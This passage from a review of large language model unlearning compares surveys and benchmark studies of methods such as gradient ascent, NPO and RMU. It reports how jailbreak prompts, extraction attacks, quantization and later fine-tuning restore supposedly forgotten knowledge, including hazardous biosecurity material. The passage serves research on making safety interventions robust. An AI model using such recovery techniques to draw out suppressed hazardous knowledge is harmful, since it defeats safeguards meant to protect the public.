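The other surveys give their judgments in prose, usually with reasons. They largely agree on gradient ascent. Sijia Liu and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to its settings and can collapse, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues add that its success depends on the data and its subject. Qiu and colleagues, citing Baluta and colleagues, report that text unlike the rest of the training data takes more gradient ascent but yields better unlearning. Text that resembles the rest is unlearned quickly but with severe damage to the model, so a single rating for gradient ascent would not cover both cases.

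The surveys disagree about preference methods. Sijia Liu and colleagues credit NPO with mitigating collapse. Qiu and colleagues list NPO and SimNPO among the simple baselines that often impair a model's general ability because, they argue, a forget set contains many words unrelated to the unwanted knowledge. Li and colleagues made a similar assessment in the first version of their survey but later gave the opposite rating, "high".

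The other surveys are less favorable to reinforcement learning than the ratings are. Quark generates text, sorts it by reward and trains the model to associate each quality level with a label, so that prompting with the best label produces better text. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues find it promising for reducing toxicity without loss of fluency, but say that it needs significantly more computation as the pool of generated text grows, and that an attacker with the weights might still extract sensitive information. Qiu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning to questions the model did not see during unlearning, but that it converges slowly and can be unstable. Neither account supports the "high" rating for efficiency.

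Sijia Liu and colleagues are the most hopeful about locating the weights that matter. They expect it to reduce the computation unlearning needs, improve the balance between forgetting and utility, and offset the added computation of training against attacks. Their wording is cautious ("shows promise", "possible dual advantages"), and their argument is about what modular models would allow. Qiu and colleagues note that most ways of finding the weights need calculations over a lot of data, which takes time and works badly when data is scarce. Ren and colleagues cite the experiments in which randomly chosen regions did as well as located ones. Only Li and colleagues rate the approach "high" for both utility and forgetting.

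The surveys agree most about filters and prompts. Qiu and colleagues describe simple guardrails as effective and low in overhead but possibly vulnerable to malicious users, which closely matches the "high, low, high" in the ratings.

The ratings leave out two kinds of method that matter in practice, including one that adds a small trainable module for each deletion request and leaves the rest of the model frozen. Qiu and colleagues consider this much better than selecting which weights to change when requests keep arriving, because one request doesn't overwrite another, though switching off the modules undoes the unlearning.

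The other is SISA and its descendants. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues say SISA guarantees exact unlearning, which no class in the ratings table can do. Splitting the data more finely reduces the computation needed for each deletion but makes the combined model worse, since no single model learns from all the data. They generally associate changing all the weights with stronger guarantees, but also with computing demands that make it impractical in most cases. This is largely compatible with the "high" efficiency rating that Li and colleagues give gradient ascent, which also changes all the weights. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also include SISA and a distillation method that needs two extra models in this group, and their objection applies mainly to those.

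### Why most of the surveys stop short of scores

Qiu and colleagues explain why it is difficult to choose an attack for scoring robustness. A weak attack may miss knowledge the model still has, but a strong enough attack can force a model to produce almost anything, including text it never memorized, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the model retained the knowledge.

A method's rating should also depend on the purpose of unlearning. Ren and colleagues want evaluations to match the developer's intention. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers now use the word "unlearning" too loosely, and notes that a method designed to block disclosure can pass the usual forget-set tests while the training data still influences the model. A column headed "robust forgetting" combines blocking disclosure and removing that influence in one scale. A filter that blocks every hazardous answer would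 deserve "high" if the aim is to block disclosure but "low" if the aim is to delete personal data.

Sijia Liu and colleagues propose comparing methods on a Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on both forgetting and utility. This is the comparison made above, but with measured scores instead of ratings. It would also show how each method trades forgetting for utility, which a one-word rating per property can't. Raising the weight of the retain loss usually improves utility but weakens forgetting, so each method traces a curve, and two curves can cross. For example, NPO might be better than RMU for a developer who can accept almost no loss of utility, and worse for one who can accept more.

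They also suggest an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card" that would record who was involved, which data the developer meant to remove, how the method was implemented and how it performed in tests. A reader could then check whether a good result came from a setting like their own.

Qiu and colleagues warn that efficiency figures from different papers are hard to compare because the hardware and software differ, even though efficiency should be the easiest of the three properties to compare, since it comes down to time and memory. Converting runtimes into GPU hours helps a little. Counting arithmetic operations removes the effect of hardware but can misjudge actual runtime. Qiu and colleagues consider it most reliable to run every algorithm under the same controlled conditions, which takes a lot of computing power.

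## Later side-by-side tests of the methods

The survey authors mostly compared other researchers' published results, but at least five studies between July 2024 and August 2026 ran several methods side by side. These studies used different models, texts and scores, and a method that ranks first in one often does badly in another.

### MUSE and its six criteria

The earliest of the five, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), predates the 2025 surveys. It bases six criteria on the needs of two groups. People who ask for a text to be deleted want the model to stop reproducing it, stop answering questions about it, and give no sign that it was in the training data. The company that runs the model wants it to keep its other abilities, handle requests that cover a lot of text, and handle successive requests.

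To look for signs of training, Lee and colleagues used a membership inference attack, which scores each text by how familiar it looks to the model. The attack's AUC is here the probability that a random forgotten text looks less familiar than a random unseen one. The privacy leak compares this figure with the retrained model's:

$$\text{leak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

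An attack no better than guessing has an AUC of about 0.5. On news articles, the AUC was 0.47 for the retrained model and close to 0 for the original model, which makes the original's leak about −100 percent. A large positive leak is also a failure, because a text also stands out if the model gives it a lower probability than text it wasn't trained on.

They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on the texts and applied eight methods. Six were gradient ascent and NPO, each alone, with a retain loss and with a KL penalty. The others were task vectors and the output formula from Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method. That formula steers away from a model overtrained on the forget set, much as the subtracted assistant does, so the result tells us about contrastive decoding and not about relabeling. These are the scores on BBC news articles, where the second and last columns of figures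 measure overlap with correct answers:

| Model | Verbatim overlap | Answers on forgotten articles | Privacy leak (%) | Answers on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
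| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Harry Potter output formula | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

Gradient ascent used alone was the only method that came close to hiding that the model had been trained on the articles, and it left the model useless. Lee and colleagues concluded that no method was ready for real use.

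The retain term mattered more here than the choice between gradient ascent and NPO. With a KL penalty, the two methods produced almost the same model, which still showed signs of having been trained on the articles. With a retain loss, both unlearned too much. Task vectors had almost no effect. In Lee and colleagues' results table, they only reduced verbatim overlap on the Harry Potter books from 99.8 to 99.7, although Lee and colleagues call them especially effective in the introduction.

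They also enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Gradient ascent, NPO and their variants lost the most utility at the largest size. Four unlearning requests in a row also reduced utility.

### Twelve methods on hazardous knowledge

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) contains the fullest comparison. It was released in October 2025 and will appear at a 2027 conference. It compares twelve methods that change the model's weights, grouped into three families. Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. Representation-misalignment methods disturb the model's activations. Rejection-based methods train the model to refuse.

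They chose WMDP because the fine-tuning that TOFU and MUSE begin with made the models much worse at following instructions. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the forget set was biosecurity text, and the retain set was Wikitext. They tuned the learning rate and the weight of the retain loss.

On one WMDP question about virus research, the original model correctly picked B, while the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both picked D. The two methods did equally well by multiple-choice accuracy. When the models had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote a vague phrase that did not answer the question.

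Fan and colleagues therefore scored written answers as well. A separate model judged whether the correct answer followed from what the unlearned model wrote, and the entailment score is the share of questions that passed this test. A low score on the forget set means the unlearned model's answers contain little of the knowledge it was meant to forget.

| Family | Method | Distinguishing feature | Entailment score |
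|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | | 0.70 |
| Divergence-driven | Gradient difference | Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.03 |
| | NPO | Bounded loss | 0.02 |
| | SimNPO | NPO without a reference model | 0.00 |
| | NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | Extra training to make the forgetting last | 0.00 each |
| Representation misalignment | RMU | Fixed random target | 0.16 |
| | RR | Turns activations away from their original direction | 0.18 |
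| | RMU+LAT | RMU with adversarial training on activations | 0.21 |
| | TAR | RMU with training against later tampering | 0.00 |
| Rejection-based | ELM | Imitates the model's own answers when told it is a novice | 0.38 |
| | DPO | Prefers refusals to true answers | 0.24 |
| | IDK+AP | Refusal training with answer preservation | 0.07 |

Two other judges, a larger model of the same kind and GPT-4o mini, gave much the same pattern.

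The divergence-driven methods look best here, but a model that produces gibberish would also score zero. Fan and colleagues checked for this by measuring utility in both formats. They used MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA for multiple choice, and GSM8K (school maths problems) and IFEval (instruction following) for written answers. They found that NPO did far worse than RMU on the written tests and describe the two methods' multiple-choice utility as comparable, though elsewhere in the paper NPO's MMLU accuracy on Llama is 0.46 and RMU's is 0.60.

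The logits suggest why. NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters to similar values, so the model's wrong choice was nearly arbitrary. RMU kept the scores closer to their original values but changed their order.

A repeat with Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another developer, gave an even wider gap in writing:

| Test of Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
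| Entailment score (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The NPO model could still answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions but solved none of the maths problems. NPO and RMU also caused less forgetting than they did on Llama, where their entailment scores were 0.02 and 0.16 respectively.

Fan and colleagues ranked the methods by averaging four ranks for each, covering forgetting and utility in each format. RMU came first overall, ahead of three methods that members of the team had helped to design (SimNPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM), so the ranking does not favor their own work. SimNPO was the best divergence-driven method and DPO the best rejection-based one. Because utility has half the weight in the ranking, a developer who cared mainly about forgetting could prefer SimNPO, which forgot more but lost utility faster as the team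 varied its settings.

In Yuan and colleagues' earlier TOFU tests, answer preservation (IDK+AP) did far better than DPO. In the later WMDP tests, DPO's utility on written answers stayed close to the original model's, while IDK+AP ranked last overall of the twelve methods. Fan and colleagues attribute this ranking to a loss that enforces refusals too strictly, and a short phase of DPO beforehand improved IDK+AP's utility. They also credit DPO with the best forgetting on written answers among the refusal methods, but IDK+AP has a lower, and so better, entailment score in their table.

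### How well the forgetting lasts

Developers often fine-tune a model again after unlearning. Fan and colleagues tested fine-tuning on the forgotten subject and on unrelated tasks such as maths problems or film reviews. Both brought back forgotten knowledge, but fine-tuning on the forgotten subject brought back more.

Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO held up better than RMU, RR, ELM and DPO when later training involved the forgotten subject, but the order could reverse when it did not. On Qwen, the NPO model scored between 0.53 and 0.70 on the forgotten material after training on unrelated tasks, and the RMU model scored between 0.32 and 0.36 (lower is better). After training on the forgotten subject, NPO scored 0.69 and RMU 0.79, so NPO's advantage was small and neither method prevented the knowledge from returning.

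The unrelated-task result matters more for a company that lets customers adapt a model to their own work. A company that publishes its weights also has to worry about people who deliberately try to restore the knowledge.

Divergence-driven methods also resisted jailbreak prompts better than RMU and RR. Fan and colleagues suspect this is partly because the damaged models can barely write anything. ELM barely resisted the prompts, while IDK+AP kept almost all of its forgetting. Methods that resisted jailbreaks also tended to resist training on the forgotten subject.

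The extra training in NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM and TAR generally helped, even against changes it was not designed for, but RMU+LAT was an exception. TAR's protection reduced its written utility to well below RMU's.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, had little effect on forgetting in the WMDP models. On MUSE's book task, 4-bit quantization raised the NPO model's score on the material to be forgotten from 2.1 to 30.3. It lowered the RMU model's score on that material from 24.4 to 8.2, but this is not clear evidence of better forgetting, because the model's score on retained material also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8.

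### One code base for every method

Some of the disagreement between papers comes from their code. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning* that researchers had used different formulas for NPO on TOFU and MUSE, and that RMU's developers had introduced it only for WMDP. They put nine methods, 16 metrics and all three benchmarks into one code base, and released more than 450 trained models.

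They also tested 12 metrics. They trained 30 models on the facts in a TOFU forget set and 30 without them, and measured how well each metric distinguished the two groups. Then they checked whether each metric's result for an unlearned model held after quantization and retraining. Extraction strength, which measures how short an opening the model needs before it can complete the answer correctly, did best overall. The truth ratio behind TOFU's forget quality separated the two groups best but was much less reliable under retraining. The four membership inference metrics had the lowest combined robustness.

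For the comparison of methods, Dorna and colleagues ran eight of them on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, allowing 27 tuning runs for each. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the forgotten tokens marked down, and AltPO is a version of DPO that prefers invented but plausible facts. Higher is better in every column, and the combined scores are harmonic means:

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
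|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

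SimNPO ranks first when the combined score includes privacy, but without privacy, gradient difference moves from last place to first. The retrained model's scores explain most of this reversal. The retrained model is the ideal, yet it scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because a model that has never read about an author can still guess part of an answer. Without privacy, its combined score would be about 0.47, lower than that of six of the eight methods, so the ranking without privacy rewards forgetting too much.

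The ranking that includes privacy also has a weakness, because its privacy scores come from the four membership inference metrics. Dorna and colleagues also left privacy out when they chose each method's settings, because measuring it requires a retrained model, so they tuned every method on a score that favors overshooting. Different settings might have given NPO a better privacy score. Dorna and colleagues say that the choice of settings can change the rankings considerably.

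### Comparisons from 2026

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, added two measurements to WMDP. One is the highest accuracy that any of several attempts to extract the forgotten knowledge achieved. The other is accuracy on boundary questions, which are safe questions close to the forgotten subject. They compared five methods, among them OrthoGrad, which Shamsian and colleagues proposed in 2025. The biology results, in percent, are:

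| Model | Method | WMDP | Highest under extraction | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Before unlearning | 69.1 | | 60.1 | 100 |
| | RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| | ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| | NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| | SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| | OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B | Before unlearning | 65.9 | | 58.7 | 98 |
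| | RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| | ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| | NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| | SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |
| | OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO have nearly the same WMDP accuracy, but extraction brings SimNPO's accuracy back up to 60.1 percent and RMU's to only 28.1 percent. On Zephyr, NPO has the lowest WMDP accuracy, RMU is the hardest to extract from, and SimNPO keeps the most boundary knowledge.

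RMU was robust on Llama, but it damaged the model's general ability. MMLU accuracy dropped by 20 points in the biology test. In the cybersecurity test it fell to 23 percent, which is below chance, so there may have been little left to extract because the model no longer worked. The Zephyr results are better evidence for the method, because RMU kept almost all of that model's MMLU accuracy and still resisted extraction best in biology.

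GPT-5.2 wrote the 100 boundary questions for each subject, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones. Diamant and colleagues describe the questions as expert-level, but Llama answered all the biology ones correctly before unlearning, compared with 69 percent of WMDP's biology questions. The boundary questions can reveal damage, but they are probably easier than the material they border.

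These results contradict those of Fan and colleagues, who found representation methods generally more vulnerable to jailbreaks than divergence-driven ones. Their version of RMU left Llama with an MMLU accuracy of 0.60, so it was a much gentler intervention than the one Diamant and colleagues tested on a model of the same size. The two teams also used different sets of attacks. The results on Zephyr show that the strength of the intervention can't fully explain the disagreement.

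RMU's scores on TOFU vary just as much. An earlier paper found that it scored below several preference-based methods. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) gave every method the same tuning procedure, and RMU scored 85.9 on the 10 percent task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That was well ahead of every preference-based method and second only to the paper's own method, which scored 91.7. Tuning selected layer 4 and a scale of 4.39 for RMU, far from the usual WMDP settings. A badly chosen layer alone can change the score considerably, as Dang and colleagues also found on WMDP.

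Di Gennaro and colleagues tested SimNPO and their own method, MASC, across the Qwen2.5 family, and found that the larger models forgot about as much as the smaller ones but kept more utility. Results from a 1-billion-parameter model, such as those of Dorna and colleagues, may therefore understate how much utility some methods preserve in the larger models that companies deploy.

### The ratings against the measurements

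Li and colleagues rated ten classes of method in May 2025. The tests cover seven of them, though often through a single method:

| Class | Rated utility | Rated robust forgetting | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Low | High | Severe damage to utility; resists training on the forgotten subject fairly well with a retain loss |
| Preference optimization | High | Medium | NPO and SimNPO keep utility on TOFU; NPO loses written ability on WMDP |
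| Representation engineering | High | Medium | RMU's utility ranges from nearly intact to destroyed; robustness depends on the test |
| Relabeling | Low | Medium | Refusal training keeps utility on TOFU and forgets almost nothing |
| Task vectors | Low | Medium | Utility almost unchanged on the news task; almost nothing forgotten |
| Contrastive decoding | Medium | Medium | Harry Potter formula halves utility on news; forgets little of the books' content |
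| Knowledge distillation | Medium | Medium | UNDIAL keeps 0.78 of utility and forgets about as much as retraining |

The ratings for gradient ascent agree best with the later tests. The results of Fan and colleagues give some support to its "high" rating for forgetting, but not to rating it above preference optimization, since NPO and SimNPO showed similar resistance.

Preference optimization's "high" rating for utility holds mainly on TOFU, where the model has to forget invented people. On WMDP, NPO left Qwen unable to do school maths. The WMDP results fit better with Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that NPO and SimNPO often impair general ability, although DPO, another preference optimization method, kept its written utility on WMDP.

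The "medium" rating for representation engineering averages opposite results. RMU holds up against later training on unrelated subjects but not against training on the forgotten subject. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression and NPO as removal, yet training Qwen on unrelated tasks restored much more of the forgotten material after NPO than after RMU.

Relabeling and task vectors are both rated "low" for utility and "medium" for forgetting. These ratings are wrong for the versions tested, which kept utility because they barely changed what the model knew. Stronger settings could reverse this. Refusal training scored almost zero for utility in the larger TOFU tasks that Yuan and colleagues ran, but 0.93 in tests by Dorna and colleagues, who used a smaller model and tuned the retain loss.

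Xu and colleagues write that conclusions about a method depend partly on the choice of retained data, the recovery tests and how researchers combine scores. RMU's results also vary with its target layer and scale, and a single rating for the whole class of methods doesn't reflect that variation.

The comparisons by Lee, Fan, Dorna and Diamant, each with colleagues, include no reinforcement learning, filter, prompt or locate-then-unlearn methods. They therefore do not test the two "high" ratings that Li and colleagues gave locate-then-unlearn.

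## How quickly the surveys' conclusions dated

New experiments contradicted some of the surveys' conclusions within a few months. Others were already out of date when they appeared, because the authors had missed existing contrary evidence or given it little weight. Two conclusions have drawn enough research to follow in detail: that gradient ascent removes knowledge from a model, and that unlearning works better when the developer first finds the weights that store the knowledge.

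### Whether gradient ascent removes knowledge

Researchers adopted gradient ascent on the intuition that running training backwards should undo it. Li and colleagues rated the method "high" for robust forgetting in May 2025. A month later, Ren and colleagues wrote that no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes the forget set's influence from a language model, and that no experiment had directly shown that it does. The experiments they collected suggest that it mostly hides the knowledge.

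Some of these experiments are attacks on unlearned models. Hongbang Yuan and colleagues recovered 54 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge with adversarial prompts, without access to the model's weights. To and Le found that larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones, which is worrying because most unlearning research uses small models. But Chen and colleagues showed that a strong enough attack on a model's input embeddings can also draw out facts the model never learned.

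In October 2024, Deeb and Roger reported that forgotten knowledge often came back when they retrained unlearned models on facts independent of it. The new data did not contain the forgotten facts, so the models must still have stored something about them.

Hong and colleagues looked inside the models to see what unlearning changes. One common account of MLP blocks treats them as a memory. The block's output for a token is

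$$M = \sum_i m_i\, v_i$$

where each $v_i$ is a value vector, a row of stored weights that can hold factual information, and $m_i$ is a coefficient that depends on the prompt. Hong and colleagues found that unlearning by fine-tuning mainly changes the coefficients. Suppose a value vector helps the model name an author's birthplace, and unlearning lowers its coefficient on such questions from 5 to 0. The model stops giving the birthplace, but the vector is intact, and any later training that raises the coefficient brings the answer back.

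Ren and colleagues also explain what makes the model withhold an answer. In earlier work, Ren and other colleagues compared a model's activations for three groups of TOFU authors: those it had to forget, those it should keep, and those it had never been trained on. Before unlearning, the activations were similar for all three groups. Afterwards, the activations for the authors to forget were far from those for the other two groups. If the model had forgotten these authors, its activations for them would resemble those for authors it had never been trained on. Thaker and colleagues found that an unlearned model also failed to answer a retained question when a forget question appeared next to it in the prompt.

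Ren and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes forget-set text and responds by acting ignorant. This fits the gradient-ascent loss, which only trains the model to make more errors when that text is in the prompt. However, recognizing a question does not prove that the model still stores the answer, since it could lose the answer and still learn to spot the question. The argument that unlearning fails to remove knowledge therefore depends mainly on the retraining experiments and the work by Hong and colleagues.

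By July 2026, Shankar and colleagues had extended this criticism to other methods. They distinguish three levels of forgetting. In behavioral suppression, the model stops giving the answer to ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, its internal encoding of the knowledge also weakens. In true forgetting, the model becomes equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They reviewed gradient-based methods, influence-function methods, and methods that update only chosen weights or small added modules, and concluded that none achieves true forgetting. Influence functions go further than gradient ascent, in their view, but depend on approximations that do not strictly hold for deep networks.

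The finding is best read to mean that no developer has demonstrated true forgetting, because no retrained version of a large model exists for comparison.

The two surveys give nearly opposite advice about how much forgetting is enough:

| Material to forget | Ren and colleagues, June 2025 | Shankar and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The law may demand strong guarantees of removal | Representation-level attenuation |
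| Hazardous knowledge | Suppressing the output may be enough | True forgetting |

Ren and colleagues start from what the law and ordinary users require, while Shankar and colleagues start from what a determined attacker, who may have the model's weights, could do. A company that publishes its weights should therefore follow Shankar and colleagues' stricter advice on hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues give the stricter advice on personal data, because a deletion request concerns what the company still holds as well as what a stranger could extract.

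### Whether it helps to find the right weights first

If a few weights store a fact, a developer can locate them and change only those. Sijia Liu and colleagues expected this to make unlearning more efficient and less damaging, and Li and colleagues rated locate-then-unlearn methods "high" for both utility and robust forgetting.

The surveys had little evidence about localization, which means finding the parts of a model to change. *SIMU* (2025), a later paper on unlearning selected neurons, notes that most of the work on localization included experiments with masked language models such as BERT, which fill in missing words. Few studies had tested whether the methods carry over to models that write text one token at a time. In 2023, Hase and colleagues had already found that causal tracing, a popular way of finding the layers involved in recalling a fact, did not reliably show where to edit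 a model to change that fact. Two of them, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, also co-wrote the survey by Sijia Liu and colleagues. Its passage on localization names causal tracing as a way to find the right layers and does not mention the 2023 study.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether localization helps unlearning. They used each of three existing localization methods to choose 10 percent of a model's value vectors, then ran NPO on only those vectors. For comparison, they also ran it on a random 10 percent. The task was to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct forget 10 percent of TOFU's authors. Random selection scored best on both models and both of the team's measures, although one margin on Llama was tiny (0.529 against 0.525).

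This could simply mean that the three methods look in the wrong place. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues built a model in which they knew where the knowledge was:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retained authors, changing all its weights. This model serves as the retrained model.
2. They picked 10 percent of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, allowing only those vectors to change. Whatever the model learned about these authors had to be there.
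3. They picked another 10 percent from the remaining vectors.
4. They ran unlearning twice, once changing only the vectors that held the knowledge and once changing only the others.

Forgetting and retention trade off against each other, so comparing two methods at an arbitrary moment can mislead. Lee and colleagues instead traced the whole course of unlearning on a graph of forgetting against retention, and measured the area under the curve. Both axes use extraction strength, and a larger area is better. These are averages over five runs:

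| Method | Llama, true location | Llama, other location | OLMo, true location | OLMo, other location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

They also compared TOFU's forget quality at the point where each model had lost 5 percent of its utility. The true location did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the other location in seven, about what chance would give. No difference was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. Five runs were too few to detect a small advantage, but the differences in the table are too small to matter much to a developer.

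Changing the wrong vectors can work because the block adds all its value vectors together. Suppose a prompt gives one vector a coefficient of 2 and another a coefficient of 1, and learning a fact added $d$ to the first vector. The block's output then contains an extra $2d$. Subtracting $2d$ from the second vector restores the old output, although the first vector still contains $d$. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues trained the other vectors in their models to match the retrained model's MLP outputs, the match was about as close as when they trained the vectors that held the knowledge.

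In this example, a prompt that uses the first vector but not the second would bring the fact back. Two models can therefore score equally well on forgetting when only one has lost the fact. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge returned. They also acknowledge that they looked only at MLP blocks and that they deliberately trained the knowledge into a small region, which does not happen in ordinary training.

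Ren and colleagues cited the experiment the following month. In October 2025, five months after it appeared, Qiu and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen ways of choosing weights in a section that does not mention the experiment.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) examined whether unlearned knowledge returns. The team trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups, and each group's data could change only its own 5 percent of the eligible weights, chosen at random. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. Because the team knew which weights held the forget set, they could measure how well each unlearning method targeted them. A score of 0.5 means a method was no better than chance at changing those weights more than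 others, and 1.0 means it targeted them perfectly.

None of the existing methods accurately targeted where the information was stored. SimNPO, which was best at making the 1-billion-parameter model forget email addresses, scored 0.515 on targeting. MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which both choose where to intervene, did no better. The team then gave the correct location to gradient difference, a simple method that had badly damaged models on TOFU. With that information, it scored 0.915, made the model forget roughly as well as SimNPO did, and preserved more of the model's utility. After further fine-tuning on other people's data, the resulting model also leaked the fewest email addresses, but it was no more resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licence numbers than the SimNPO model.

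These results suggest that changing the right weights makes forgetting last longer, even if it does not improve the scores measured straight after unlearning. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Boglioni and colleagues did not run gradient difference on an equally large set of wrong weights as a control, so some of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights. They also warn that ordinary training may not store knowledge in such a compact form. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start, which is close to the old idea behind SISA.

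*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) argued that knowing where a model stores a fact does not show where a particular loss should act. Its method ranks weights for the loss in use and can revise its choice as training changes the model. On a version of TOFU, its initial choice of weights beat ten other ways of choosing in 19 of 20 comparisons, but several of the margins were close to zero.

The "high" rating for robust forgetting may prove right for a method that is given the location of the knowledge, but no tested method could find that location. *LACUNA* also gives some support to Sijia Liu and colleagues' hope that localization would limit damage to the model, but again only when the location is known.

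### Publication delays and missing work

A survey's date is often hard to pin down. Sijia Liu and colleagues first posted theirs in February 2024, and the journal version came out twelve months later. They had revised the text by then and added newer work, such as MUSE, which appeared in July 2024, so a reader of the revised text cannot tell which judgments date from February 2024. Xu and colleagues list six earlier surveys of language model unlearning in a comparison table and date all of them 2025, although those by Sijia Liu and colleagues and by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had appeared in early 2024.

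Individual experiments also take time to reach a conference. Lee and colleagues posted their localization experiment in May 2025, revised it in September, and published it in November at EMNLP, a language technology conference. A survey author who read only conference proceedings would have learned of it six months late.

Qiu and colleagues point out that some earlier surveys lack the extensive research published after October 2024. Some of the strongest evidence against older conclusions is also recent. Deeb and Roger released their retraining experiments in October 2024, and the localization experiment followed in May 2025. A survey that stops before October 2024 therefore covers the methods but omits some of the strongest reasons to doubt them.

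The repeated claims that no comprehensive survey existed are of little help in deciding what to skip, because each team meant something different by "comprehensive". In their revised text, Sijia Liu and colleagues still compared their survey with only two preliminary ones from 2023. Shankar and colleagues call the survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues comprehensive but fault it for not examining robustness.

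Some of the legal background dated as well. In June 2025, Ren and colleagues cited Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, as a reason to develop unlearning in the United States. They stressed its call for techniques that can separate personal data from the systems that process it. President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025. They discussed no other American rules, so their account of American law described nothing in force. This problem does not affect their discussion of European law, which covers the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. Xu and colleagues cite the GDPR and deletion rights under Californian and Canadian privacy law, which do not depend on a presidential order.

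### The gaps in months

The table lists the date of each claim alongside the date of the evidence against it or of the work that went beyond it. Dates refer to first release unless noted otherwise.

| Claim | Who made it and when | Contrary or newer evidence | When the evidence appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent forgets robustly | Li and colleagues, May 2025 | Deeb and Roger, October 2024 | 7 months before |
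| Preference optimization preserves utility well | Li and colleagues, May 2025 | Fan and colleagues' tests on hazardous knowledge, October 2025 | 5 months after |
| Locating weights first improves unlearning | Sijia Liu and colleagues, late-2024 revision | Hase and colleagues on model editing, 2023 | At least 10 months before |
| The same | The same | Lee and colleagues on localization, May 2025 | About 6 months after |
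| Locate-then-unlearn is strong on utility and forgetting | Li and colleagues, May 2025 | Lee and colleagues on localization, May 2025 | Same month |
| Knowledge belongs to specific weights, which are worth locating | Qiu and colleagues, October 2025 | Lee and colleagues on localization, May 2025 | 5 months before |
| Random weights do as well as the right ones | Ren and colleagues, June 2025, citing the localization experiment | Boglioni and colleagues, July 2026 | 13 months after |
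| No comprehensive survey exists | Li and colleagues, early 2025 | Sijia Liu and colleagues, February 2024 | About a year before |
| A US executive order supports unlearning | Ren and colleagues, June 2025 | Revocation of the order, January 2025 | 5 months before |
| The review is comprehensive and up to date | Qiu and colleagues, October 2025 | Xu and colleagues add agents and their memory, September 2026 | 11 months after |

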